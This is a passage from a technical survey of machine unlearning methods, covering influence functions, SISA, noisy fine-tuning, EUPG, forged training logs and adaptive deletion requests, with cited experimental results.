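At four bytes per number, a model of M bytes has a Hessian of M²/4 bytes. This rule gives the 4.298 terabytes that Zhang and colleagues calculated for DyGFormer, which has just over a million weights. By the same rule, a network with 20,000 weights has a Hessian of 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, while one with 4.36 million weights has a Hessian of 76 terabytes. Whether storing the Hessian is practical therefore depends much more on the network's size than on its type.

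GIF doesn't pay this cost, however, because it never stores the Hessian. Its correction needs only H⁻¹v, where v is a single list of numbers, one per weight, calculated from the deleted data and the neighbours it affected. Software can work out the product of H with any such list directly, by measuring how the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. This takes about as much memory as a few copies of the weights. GIF starts with x = v and repeats

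new x = v + x − Hx/s,

where s is a scaling number. If the repetition settles down, x/s is the required H⁻¹v. For DyGFormer, x would take up only as much memory as the weights, about 4 megabytes. The memory objection therefore doesn't apply to GIF as Wu and colleagues implemented it. They report times of 0.12 to 1.02 seconds for deleting 5 per cent of the connections, against 6 to 110 seconds for retraining.

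A less obvious difficulty is choosing s, because the value that works depends on the architecture. (Wu and colleagues write s as a multiplier, but larger values helped the calculation settle in their experiments, which makes sense only if s is a divisor.) A graph convolutional network (GCN) worked well with s = 1,000 on two datasets, while GAT needed more than 16,000 on one and 20,000 on the other. Below these values, accuracy was poor. Wu and colleagues could identify good values by comparing the results with a retrained model, but a company using GIF to avoid retraining wouldn't have one.

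Wu and colleagues advise choosing a large s, but they stop after 100 repetitions, and for a fixed number of repetitions a larger s gives a smaller correction. At s = 20,000, the correction in any direction where the loss curves upwards is at most about 0.5 per cent of v, which is far short of H⁻¹v wherever the curvature is well below 200. A model that has hardly changed will usually remain accurate, so high accuracy at a large s is weak evidence of unlearning. Wu and colleagues were aware of the general problem and devised a better check. They added false connections between papers of different classes, trained on the corrupted graph, and then used GIF to unlearn the false connections. Accuracy recovered by more than it did with an ordinary influence function, by about 2 to 5 per cent on GCN, so GIF was removing at least some of the false connections' effect.

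Other methods avoid the Hessian but have their own storage or memory limits. One "Hessian-free" method in Mu and Klabjan's comparison of storage needs keeps one number per model weight for every training record. For a model the size of DyGFormer, that would take 41 gigabytes for the company's 10,000 records and 41 terabytes for 10 million. The memory that Gradient Transformation needs grows with the number of weights multiplied by the width of its auxiliary network, which was 32 in the experiments.

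Detecting any of these patterns takes more than one measurement of time or memory. A proper test involves running the method on at least two sizes of the same architecture and at least two sizes of dataset, and reporting how peak memory and running time grow.

### Does it forget and stay accurate?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence here because they ran the same methods on the same data with very different networks, all of which predict whether two nodes will connect at a given time. Gradient Transformation relabels each deleted connection as "no connection" and calculates the gradient of the loss under these false labels. Applying that gradient directly would make the network predict "no connection" for the deleted connections and would probably damage its other predictions, so the method uses an auxiliary network to convert the gradient into a weight update.

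The auxiliary network learns from a loss with four parts. The two most heavily weighted parts encourage the main network to keep predicting the retained connections correctly and to make predictions on retained data with a similar distribution to its predictions on validation data. The other two parts have a tenth of the weight. One rewards the main network for no longer predicting the deleted connections, and the other keeps this from going too far by comparing the deleted connections with others that involve the same nodes but never took place. This training procedure requires the main network to have gradients but doesn't otherwise depend on its architecture.

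DyGFormer is a transformer, GraphMixer consists mostly of fully connected layers, and CAWN samples random walks through the graph. The table gives results for the first two. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) on test data, which is the probability that the network ranks a real connection above a false one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | DyGFormer: retraining | DyGFormer: fine-tuning | DyGFormer: Gradient Transformation | GraphMixer: retraining | GraphMixer: fine-tuning | GraphMixer: Gradient Transformation |
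|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| UCI | 0.942 | 0.785 | 0.940 | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Reddit | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| MOOC | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.851 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.837 |
| LastFM | 0.868 | 0.585 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| Enron | 0.871 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.849 |

Testing only GraphMixer would overstate how well plain fine-tuning works across architectures. On GraphMixer, it stays within about 0.02 of retraining on every dataset and is slightly ahead on UCI, a record of messages in an online community. On DyGFormer, the same method with the same data falls from 0.942 to 0.785.

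The average of 0.785 comes from five runs whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.286. Four runs at about 0.93 and one at about 0.21 would produce almost exactly those numbers. If that is what happened, fine-tuning on DyGFormer usually works but occasionally wrecks the model, rather than making it a little worse every time. A company could catch a wrecked model by checking its accuracy before releasing it. On LastFM, a dataset of music listening, the damage was more consistent, with an average of 0.585 and a standard deviation of 0.068.

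Forgetting also varied with the architecture. On LastFM, the retrained DyGFormer predicted "no connection" for 31 per cent of the deleted connections. After fine-tuning, it did so for 91 per cent, so the network had learned to predict "no connection" for those particular connections. Gradient Transformation gave 28 per cent, close to retraining. On GraphMixer, all three methods gave between 29 and 31 per cent.

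Gradient Transformation is the steadier method, but its weak results are also on DyGFormer. It lost 0.07 of AUC on LastFM. On Enron, a set of company emails, its accuracy on the retained data averaged 82 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points, against 93 per cent for retraining. It beat retraining by 0.10 on MOOC, but that result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count any gain in accuracy as a success, but a model that scores much higher than the retrained one also differs from it. It may still be benefiting from the deleted data, or from the validation data that its loss uses.

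The researchers tested CAWN on three of the six datasets. With this architecture, Gradient Transformation came within about 0.001 of retraining on Wikipedia and Reddit and was 0.027 ahead on Enron. They also checked whether each unlearned model's test predictions agreed more often with the retrained model's than with the original's, and found that they did in about 81 per cent of cases. That figure pools all the networks, so it doesn't show whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in one architecture.

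### From small networks to transformers

Noisy fine-tuning shows that a method can keep its guarantee on a new architecture but lose its usefulness. Koloskova and colleagues tested it on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. With ε = 1, the larger network took 23 passes through the data to reach 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 30 for retraining. They also put a three-layer classifier on top of a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied unlearning only to the classifier. This reached 85 per cent accuracy about 10 per cent faster than retraining.

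*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* includes the same method's results on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. The model's size may explain more of this failure than the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Every weight receives noise at every step, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. The same paper includes a fully connected network for handwritten digits with 4.36 million weights, about a thousand times as many as the digit network of Koloskova and colleagues. With equal noise per weight, the noise vector would be 33 times as long. This network isn't a transformer, but it didn't recover under the stricter privacy settings either.

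The proposed repair divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that each step disturbs the network less. When the task was to forget one class of CIFAR-10, the repaired method reached 83.4 per cent test accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1 per cent in 46 minutes. The repair also changes the guarantee, because the original proof covers any two starting points within the limit C₀, while the new version uses an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models, taken from ten pairs of training runs. The certificate now depends on that estimate being right for the architecture, training routine and kind of deletion, and a developer who changes any of these should estimate the distance again.

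Some such compromise is arguably unavoidable. Suppose a certificate holds for every starting point, including a network with random weights. If the procedure turns a trained network into an accurate unlearned one in a few steps, the certificate implies that it does nearly as well from random weights. With ε = 1, for example, if the procedure has a 10 per cent chance of ending with poor accuracy from the trained network, it has at most about a 27 per cent chance from the random one. The procedure would then be a fast way to train from scratch, and the developer could have used it for retraining. This argument applies only when the number of steps doesn't depend on the starting point, as in noisy fine-tuning.

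Outside images and graphs, *TraceHiding* (Faraji and Papagelis, 2025) tested unlearning on five networks that identify people from their movements around a city. The method trains a student network to copy the original on retained journeys and to forget the deleted ones, with more pressure to forget unusual journeys. The paper reports consistent results across all five networks, and unlearning up to 40 times faster than retraining. The five networks belong to only three families, though most papers on unlearning cover fewer. GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a journey one step at a time; BERT and ModernBERT are transformers; and GCN-TULHOR uses a graph.

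Chen and Yang's two T5 language models differ in size but share a design, so they test whether a method works at different scales rather than on different architectures. A mixture-of-experts model would be a harder test. It has a small router that sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Fine-tuning could lower the model's score on the forget set just by training the router to send that text to other experts, leaving the expert that had learned it intact. Training those other experts to forget the text could also damage their performance on the topics they normally handle. To check for rerouting, a tester can record the router's choices before unlearning, force the unlearned model to repeat them, and see whether the forgotten material returns.

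Routing also affects the guarantees. When the router switches from one expert to another, the model's output can jump, which violates the smoothness assumption behind Rewind-to-Delete. The proof for noisy fine-tuning would still hold, since it relies only on clipping and noise. But mixture-of-experts models tend to be very large, and noisy fine-tuning does worst on large models.

### How much testing earns the word "general"

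A tester should try a method on the architectures where it is most likely to fail, because one clear failure refutes a claim of generality, while successes can't prove it for untried architectures. Methods that add noise are most likely to fail on larger networks, and influence-function methods on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues warn that GIF's estimates become inaccurate as layers accumulate, but all four networks they tested had two layers. All four also pass messages between neighbours in a graph, so GIF's good results are weak evidence that it would work on a different kind of graph network, such as DyGFormer.

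A reasonable minimum would be three architectures that process information in different ways, with at least one tested at two sizes a factor of ten apart. Zhang and colleagues test at least three such architectures, but none at two sizes that far apart. The dataset and forget set should stay the same across architectures, since otherwise differences in the results could come from the data. The method's settings should stay the same too, unless the developer supplies a rule for choosing them that doesn't require a retrained model.

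The number of runs matters as much as the number of architectures. If fine-tuning ruins DyGFormer in one run out of five, a researcher who does three runs has about an even chance of never seeing it happen. The results should therefore include the worst run as well as the average.

An architecture should also count only if the test on it could have shown the method failing. Mu and Klabjan tested a small network that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will stay longer than a week. After unlearning, their membership inference attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.51 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) against every method, including plain fine-tuning and full retraining. On ResNet-18 with photographs of celebrities, the stronger of the two attacks scored from 0.68 to 0.87, with retraining at 0.81. Only the ResNet-18 test showed a difference between the methods, so the paper offers real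 evidence of forgetting on just one of its two architectures.

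## Checking whether a method can be applied to a model already trained

Rewind-to-Delete works on a finished model only if the developer saved a copy of the weights partway through training. Many developers do this in case a run crashes, but not all, so the method may work on one finished model and not another. A comparison is more useful if it lists what each method needs and when, because the label "post-processing" alone leaves out this requirement.

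### What each method needs

Every method in this table needs the trained weights, or an earlier copy of them. The other requirements differ.

| Method | Before or during training | Forget set at deletion | Retained set at deletion | Adds parts to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Split the data; save weights before each slice | No | Affected shards only | No, but uses many models |
| Guo and colleagues | Add a random term to the loss | Yes | Yes | No |
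| DeltaGrad | Save weights and gradients at every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Save one copy of the weights | No | Yes | No |
| EUPG | Protect the data; save a model trained on it | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the retained set, with or without noise | Nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient ascent | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| GNNDelete | Nothing | Yes | Nearby part of the graph | Yes |

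The forget-set column matters because a user who asks for erasure may not want the company to keep the record long enough to calculate gradients from it. With SISA or fine-tuning on the retained set, the company can delete the record before unlearning.

SISA requires the most preparation, but a company that has done none can still adopt it later. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so training 20 models on 500 records each takes about as long as training one model on 10,000. When the first deletion request arrives, the company could therefore switch to SISA in roughly the time one retraining takes, leaving out the 100 deleted records. Saving the model after each slice helps only if the model can continue learning from where it stopped. A decision tree can't, because its splits depend on the data available when it was built, so it has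 to be rebuilt for each new slice.

Guo and colleagues' method needs only one preparation, a random term in the training loss, which the company can't add after training. If the company trained its logistic regression without that term, it can still take the Newton step but gets no certificate. For least-squares regression, the step is exact, so the method works on any finished model. Not every Newton-step method needs this term. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test a related method that adds its noise after the update and has a certificate for convex losses.

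*DeltaGrad* (2020) doesn't change training, but it needs a log of the weights and gradients at every step. To delete data, it calculates some gradients exactly and estimates the rest from the log. For a network the size of DyGFormer, a log of 1,000 steps would take about 8.3 gigabytes. For a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, it would take 28 terabytes. A company without a log could retrain the model to create one, but retraining without the forget set would already remove the data's influence.

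Fine-tuning needs data but no preparation during the original training. This is also true of the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, which has a certified guarantee, so such guarantees don't always require preparation.

Differential privacy is at the other extreme, since it is applied entirely during training. Guo and colleagues point out that if training limits what the model reveals about any one record, the company can do nothing in response to a deletion request and still meet the definition of certified removal. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, because the record's influence is small but never zero. The guarantee also weakens as more records are deleted. A model with ε = 0.1 for one record has ε = 10 for a group of 100.

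Zero-shot methods use none of the training data. Some instead generate artificial inputs that the model treats as typical of a class. This may be enough to remove a whole class, but it is hard to see how a company could remove 100 particular customers without using their records. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* requires less than most certified methods, but Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, list it among the methods that rely on access to the distribution of the retained data.

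### Changing the model's structure

Architecture invariance is separate from whether a method can be applied to a trained model, and Zhang and colleagues rightly give it its own column. GNNDelete, for example, changes the model's structure but needs no preparation. EUPG needs a lot of preparation, even though it leaves the structure unchanged.

*Unlink to Unlearn* (2024) describes GNNDelete as adding a linear transformation after each layer of the original network. One part of the training loss makes the network forget the deleted edges, and another repairs the numbers that represent the nodes around them. If each node has 128 numbers, a transformation adds 16,384 weights, or about 66 kilobytes, which would rarely matter except on a very small device.

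If a transformation acted on every node, the company could usually multiply it into the next layer's weights, removing the extra layer. But it acts only on nodes near a deleted edge, so the deployed model needs a list of the nodes to transform, and anyone who sees the list learns roughly where the deletions were made. Architecture invariance therefore matters most when the company gives its model to other people, who might read this list or remove the added layers to recover the original network. It also matters when the model runs on software built for one fixed structure.

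### Protecting the data and rolling back

With EUPG, a method by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, preparing the data in advance can let later deletions take little computation. In one version, the company sorts its 10,000 records into clusters of at least k similar customers and shuffles each column within a cluster. Ages, incomes and postcodes stay in the cluster but are attached to different people. With k = 30, someone trying to match a real customer to a shuffled record should succeed at most one time in 30. A second version adds noise to the records to make them differentially private.

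The company trains a base model on these protected records. This model learns only general patterns, so the company fine-tunes a copy on the original records to make it accurate enough to deploy. The copy has no privacy guarantee, because it was trained on everyone's real data. When a deletion request arrives, the company discards the copy and fine-tunes the base model again on the retained set only.

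Deletion is quick because the base model has already learned most of the task. On the CIFAR-10 photographs with k = 30, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues fine-tuned for 5 epochs (passes through the data), which took 24 seconds, against 417 seconds for retraining. Preparation took much longer, with 327 seconds to protect the images, 474 to train the base model and 25 to fine-tune the first copy. That is about 400 seconds more than ordinary training, so avoiding a single retraining roughly makes up for the extra time.

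A company with an ordinary classifier gains nothing from EUPG on its first request. It would have to protect the data and train a base model, which takes longer than retraining without the 100 users.

The term "post-processing" can cause confusion when classifying EUPG because it has two meanings. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues require a privacy guarantee that is "immune to post-processing", a phrase from differential privacy. It means that no later calculation on the protected data can weaken the guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't go back to the original records. The base model therefore inherits the guarantee. In a comparison table, "post-processing" means that a method works on a finished model, and EUPG isn't a post-processing method in that sense.

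The immunity also requires that fine-tuning on the retained records not bring back information about the deleted ones, so Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues assume that an attacker knows of no dependencies between the two sets. That assumption may fail if two members of a household have the same address and similar spending, and only one has their record deleted, and it could fail for retraining too.

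### Why the weights can't show that unlearning happened

Suppose a company claims to have retrained its model without a certain customer's data and gives an inspector the training log. The log contains the weights at each step and the batch of records used to compute the next weights. The inspector recalculates every step and accepts it if the result matches the logged weights within a small tolerance, which is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

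*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company could cheat. For each batch that contained the customer's data, the company finds another batch without it that produces almost the same update. It records the substitute in the log and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The log is now a plausible record of training without the customer's data, but it ends at exactly the model that the company trained with that data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

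Forging is possible because each update averages the gradients of a batch. The larger the batch, the closer its average tends to be to the average over all the data, so large batches tend to produce similar updates. Thudi and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the error was around 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from a fixed set of only 1,000 images.

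The same weights can therefore come from training with a record or without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a retrained model's weights can't define unlearning, since a company could claim success without changing anything. They also argue that a forger could pass a comparison of model distributions by adjusting how often training draws each batch. But that adjustment changes the learning algorithm. If the definition fixes the algorithm in advance, including how it draws batches, doing nothing no longer counts as unlearning. This agrees with their conclusion that an outsider has to check which procedure the company ran.

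Forging does not always save work. To hide one record, the company has to try M candidate batches for every epoch of training. Retraining on MNIST with batches of 1,000 takes 60 steps per epoch, so if M is above 60, forging takes more computation than actually retraining.

Later papers also question whether a forged log would escape detection. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than the differences from honestly repeating a calculation, so a careful inspector could set a tolerance that catches the forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves a limit on how much of the space of possible data could forge a given update, and this limit shrinks quickly as the tolerance tightens.

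These replies make logs more trustworthy, but they don't help an inspector who has only the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes up the task that Thudi and colleagues set. Its framework uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and includes defences against two known forging attacks. So even a certificate for noisy fine-tuning reassures outsiders only if they can confirm that the company added the noise.

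### When the result depends on the order of training

Yu and colleagues identify a limit that applies even to an honest company. They study "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients calculated on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent. Local methods are popular for large language models because the computation they need doesn't grow with the retained set. The goal is "retrain equivalence", which means that the unlearned model's predictions are within a set distance of a retrained model's.

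Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety. Two models that went through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. A local method that doesn't know the order treats both models alike. Yu and colleagues prove for a simple case that such a method can't bring both to the same target.

Their proof uses linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Each stage fits its own dataset while keeping the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the order leaves a trace. Gradient ascent on the forget set then changes the gap between the two models' weights according to

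gap after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ · initial gap, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

Here X holds the k forget-set inputs, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With one weight, one input equal to 1 and η = 0.05, M is 0.1. The gap between the two models then grows by 10 per cent per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Once the gap is large enough, at least one of the two models must be far from the retrained model.

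The theorem alone supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, gradient ascent on a squared loss pushes the weights towards infinity if it runs long enough, so nobody would run it that long. Second, if training order matters, each of the two models should arguably match its own retrained model, trained in the same order but without the forget set.

The experiments address both objections fairly well. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or last. The other three stages kept the same order, so removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in all four versions, and they share one target.

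After one epoch of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training, 7.2 when they came second, 8.2 when they came third and only 2.9 when they came last. The results of the two other local methods tested also depended on the order. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last. For the two largest models, the side effect on accuracy in a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

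Different starting points could explain part of this, since a model that has just learned to refuse does so more confidently. But Yu and colleagues also found pairs of Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model two phrasings of the same unsafe answer, then used gradient ascent on one. The model forgot only that phrasing for four of the six training orders and forgot both for the other two.

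The experiments didn't measure how far any of these models was from a retrained one, so they don't rule out that one order happens to work well. But they show that a developer who knows only the weights and the forget set can't count on it. Someone who downloads a published model and wants to remove something from it is in this position.

Yu and colleagues' theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, prepare for unlearning during training, or come with certified procedures, so a company that still has its retained set can use methods the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem does not apply to noisy fine-tuning because the noise hides any difference between the models it starts from, so their training history no longer matters.

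### Preparing in advance or removing afterwards

Preparing for deletions before training can give a strong guarantee with little computation per deletion, but this isn't possible for a model already in use. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a company with such a model can have either a guarantee or high accuracy with little computation, but often not both.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured how much influence forgotten data still has after various unlearning methods. They repeatedly included a random subset of candidate examples in the training data, unlearned that subset, and tried to tell from the resulting model which candidates had been included. The more often they guessed correctly, the larger the minimum ε they could prove for the method. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, plain fine-tuning on the retained set had an ε of at least 81.5 when the forget set was chosen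 at random, which is so large that it guarantees practically nothing. The lower bound for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning was 79.5, but only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's text. The bounds for Rewind-to-Delete and noisy fine-tuning were very small.

The contrast is probably less sharp than these numbers make it look. The auditors used 4,500 single images as candidates for the uncertified methods but six batches of 750 for the certified ones. With six batches and 100 runs, their formula gives a bound of only about 3.2 even if every guess is right. The bound for noisy fine-tuning also stayed near zero when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which suggests that the test is too insensitive to detect weak guarantees of this kind. Koloskova, one of the auditors, also helped to design noisy fine-tuning. None of this affects the poor result for plain fine-tuning, the easiest method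 to apply to a finished model.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues compared the overhead of guarantees by removing 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18. SISA isolates data in shards during training, EUPG protects it before training, and noisy fine-tuning starts from an ordinary trained model. Filtering the images out before training would have produced the same model as retraining, so the first row also shows the results of filtering.

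| Method | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion | Time for the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.7% | 94.3% | 417 s |
| SISA, 5 shards | 87.3% | 69.2% | 530 s |
| EUPG, k = 30 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 24 s |
| EUPG, ε = 1 | 83.5% | 83.2% | 24 s |
| Noisy fine-tuning, ε = 1 | 94.7% | 45.9% | 24 s |

SISA took as long as it did because the random forget set included images from all five shards. Its drop in accuracy is harder to explain. Exact unlearning should produce the model that SISA would have trained from the remaining 95 per cent of the images, and losing a random 5 per cent can't plausibly lower accuracy by 18 points. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues attribute the drop to the small shards and slices, but those were there before the deletion as well. The retraining step may have been shorter than the original training, in which case the row understates SISA's accuracy.

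The two rows with ε = 1 aren't equivalent either. The certificate for noisy fine-tuning covers the whole forget set, while EUPG's guarantee covers differences of up to 16 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. By the usual rule for combining such guarantees, hiding a whole image would correspond to an ε of 64.

Even so, the table shows when each approach reduces accuracy. EUPG lowers it by about nine points from the first day, whether or not anyone ever asks for deletion, while noisy fine-tuning leaves it intact until the first request and then cuts it by about half. More fine-tuning helps both. After 50 epochs, EUPG with ε = 1 reached 92.6 per cent and noisy fine-tuning reached 70.9. But 50 epochs take more than half as long as retraining, so by that point many companies would do better to retrain.

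Small networks largely avoid the problem. On three datasets of personal records about income, heart disease and credit, noisy fine-tuning came within half a percentage point of retraining and took 1.5 to 5.6 seconds, while retraining took 18 to 53. The company in the running example, with a small classifier and 10,000 customer records, may be able to get a certificate for its finished model without any advance preparation.

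## Checking whether a method can handle data that keeps changing

So far, the company's 100 deletion requests have arrived together and its other records have stayed the same. In practice, customers leave on different days while new ones join. In tables and papers on unlearning, "dynamic" can refer to any of these situations:

- Deletion requests arrive one after another.
- People decide what to delete after seeing what earlier models revealed.
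- New records arrive between deletions.
- The order of the records in time carries meaning, as in a log of who contacted whom.
- The company goes on training the model after unlearning.

A single mark for "dynamic" can't cover all five. Sharding, for example, can take in new records, but it slows down when many people ask to have their data deleted, and its guarantee can fail when those requests depend on the model.

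### A stream of deletion requests

Suppose the company has 20 equal shards and k randomly chosen customers ask to leave. Each deletion misses a particular shard with probability 0.95, so all k miss it with probability 0.95ᵏ. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20(1 − 0.95ᵏ).

If training time is proportional to the amount of data, each shard takes a twentieth as long as a full retraining.

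| Deletions handled together | Expected shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

The row for 60 agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

Handling 100 requests one at a time would take 100 shard retrainings, the equivalent of five full ones. Handling them in five batches of 20 would take about 64 shard retrainings, or 3.2 full ones. A single batch of 100 would take about one full retraining, with or without shards. Sharding is therefore most useful to a company that has to act on each request quickly, and it saves almost nothing if the company can legally wait until all 100 have arrived.

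Wang, Huai and Wang (2023), in *Inductive Graph Unlearning*, measured this pattern with GUIDE, their sharding method for graphs. Unlearning time rose as they deleted more nodes, then levelled off once every shard needed retraining. Unlearning was still faster than training one network on the whole graph.

With approximate methods, small errors can build up over successive rounds of requests. To test for this, the right reference after round t is the one *FIT to Forget* (2026) defines, a model retrained without any of the data from the first t requests. A tester should compare the unlearned model with this reference after every round, checking the earlier forget sets as well as the newest one, and record how long each round takes. The test should run for as many rounds as the company expects between scheduled retrainings. Testing a sudden flood of requests is also worthwhile, because *FIT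 to Forget* and Xu and colleagues both warn that someone could send requests maliciously to ruin the model.

### Requests that respond to the model

Suppose a researcher shows that the company's classifier leaks information about a certain group of customers, and many of them ask the company to delete their data. Their requests depend on the model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) calls such requests adaptive and shows that they can break a guarantee that holds perfectly for requests fixed in advance.

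The difficulty with sharding is that the company keeps its old random split, whereas a full retraining would draw a new one. What remains of the old split is statistically equivalent to a new one if the requests don't depend on the split, but may not be otherwise.

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which every record has an exact copy. Each record goes at random to one of three shards, and each shard's model memorises its own records and can't answer for any others. The three models then vote. When a record and its copy land in different shards, two of the three models give the right answer, so the vote is right. This happens for about two thirds of the records.

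Now someone who can see only the predictions asks to delete every record that the vote gets right. In each remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so only one model was trained on them and the vote is always wrong. After a full retraining with a new split, the vote would again be right about two thirds of the time.

They also attacked SISA with real networks on three image datasets, this time making the separate models public. As in membership inference, the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, and then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. After a full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the other half about 50 per cent of the time. With SISA, the figure was clearly different, so the deletions had left a detectable trace.

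The fix is to hide the random choices made in training, which for SISA include the assignment of records to shards. If the published predictions are differentially private with respect to those choices, rather than the training records as is usual, they reveal little about the shards, and a weaker form of the original guarantee still holds. The company would add noise to the vote, and each prediction would use up part of a fixed privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the company has to reassign the records and retrain every shard.

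With a total budget of ε = 0.5, the largest the theorem allows, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01 for each prediction, the formula permits only 22 predictions between full retrainings. Those predictions would also be poor. By the standard formula for a noisy vote, if 20 models all gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question, the vote would return it only about 52 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants won't be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise stopped the attack with a modest loss of accuracy, but this result covers only one attack.

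Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request arrives, avoid the problem. By that reasoning, the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues should be safe, because its guarantee holds for any starting weights and it draws new noise each time. Gupta and colleagues also count Guo and colleagues' method as safe, which is less obvious because its random term was drawn during the original training.

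Comparison tables rarely make this distinction clear. Xu and colleagues list failure in the adaptive setting as a weakness of GraphEraser but not of SISA, although Gupta and colleagues attacked SISA.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that an algorithm can satisfy a stricter version of their definition and still expose deleted records in later models. For example, a model might reveal something about one customer that influences whether other people leave. The remaining records would then carry information about that customer, even after the customer's own record is deleted. Retraining wouldn't help, because it would use the same remaining records. *Forget Unlearning* instead relies on differential privacy for the records themselves.

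To test a method against adaptive requests, a tester can query the published model and use its answers to choose which records to delete. Deleting the records that the model predicts most confidently is a good start. The tester should then repeat the whole process many times and compare the results with those of full retraining with new random seeds. A test that picks deletions at random would miss failures caused by adaptive requests.

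### New records between deletions

In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) handle additions and deletions the same way. Each update is a record with an instruction to add or delete it. After each update, the company starts from its previous weights and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the current data. It adds random noise to the weights before publishing them.

Two facts keep errors from building up. First, when the loss is strongly convex, one record can move the best weights only a short distance, at most s. Second, if the loss is also smooth, the gradient steps reduce the distance to the best weights to a fixed fraction r of what it was. The error, meaning the distance between the company's weights and the best ones for the current data, therefore obeys

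new error ≤ r(old error + s).

If r is 0.1 and the error starts at zero, the error is at most 0.1s after one update, 0.11s after two and 0.111s after three. It never exceeds rs/(1 − r), which is s/9 here, so the company can use the same amount of noise for every update.

As long as the dataset never shrinks below half its original size, the distance s is at most 4L/(mn), where L limits the gradient from any one record, m is the minimum curvature and n is the original number of records. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and m = 0.01, s is at most 0.04.

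In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel and colleagues call an unlearning method "strong" if, at a fixed accuracy, the computation per update grows at most logarithmically with the number of updates. They call Guo and colleagues' method "weak" because its error grows in proportion to the number of updates. The paper's main theorem proves that errors stay bounded for strongly convex losses, although Xu and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that errors can accumulate over many rounds. Their warning is fair for deep networks, where the bound isn't guaranteed.

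The algorithm has two versions. In one, the company privately keeps the weights from before noise was added and starts the next update from them. These private weights may still contain traces of deleted records, so this version wouldn't satisfy a rule that covers everything the company stores. The other version starts from the published, noisy weights and takes a few more steps to make up for the noise. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues could prove useful results only for the version with private weights.

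The noise also helps protect privacy when outsiders can compare the models from before and after a deletion. Neel and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found that such comparisons made membership inference against SISA easier. The method from Neel and colleagues adds new noise to every published model, so seeing both models at most doubles ε and δ. The protection weakens as an observer collects more versions.

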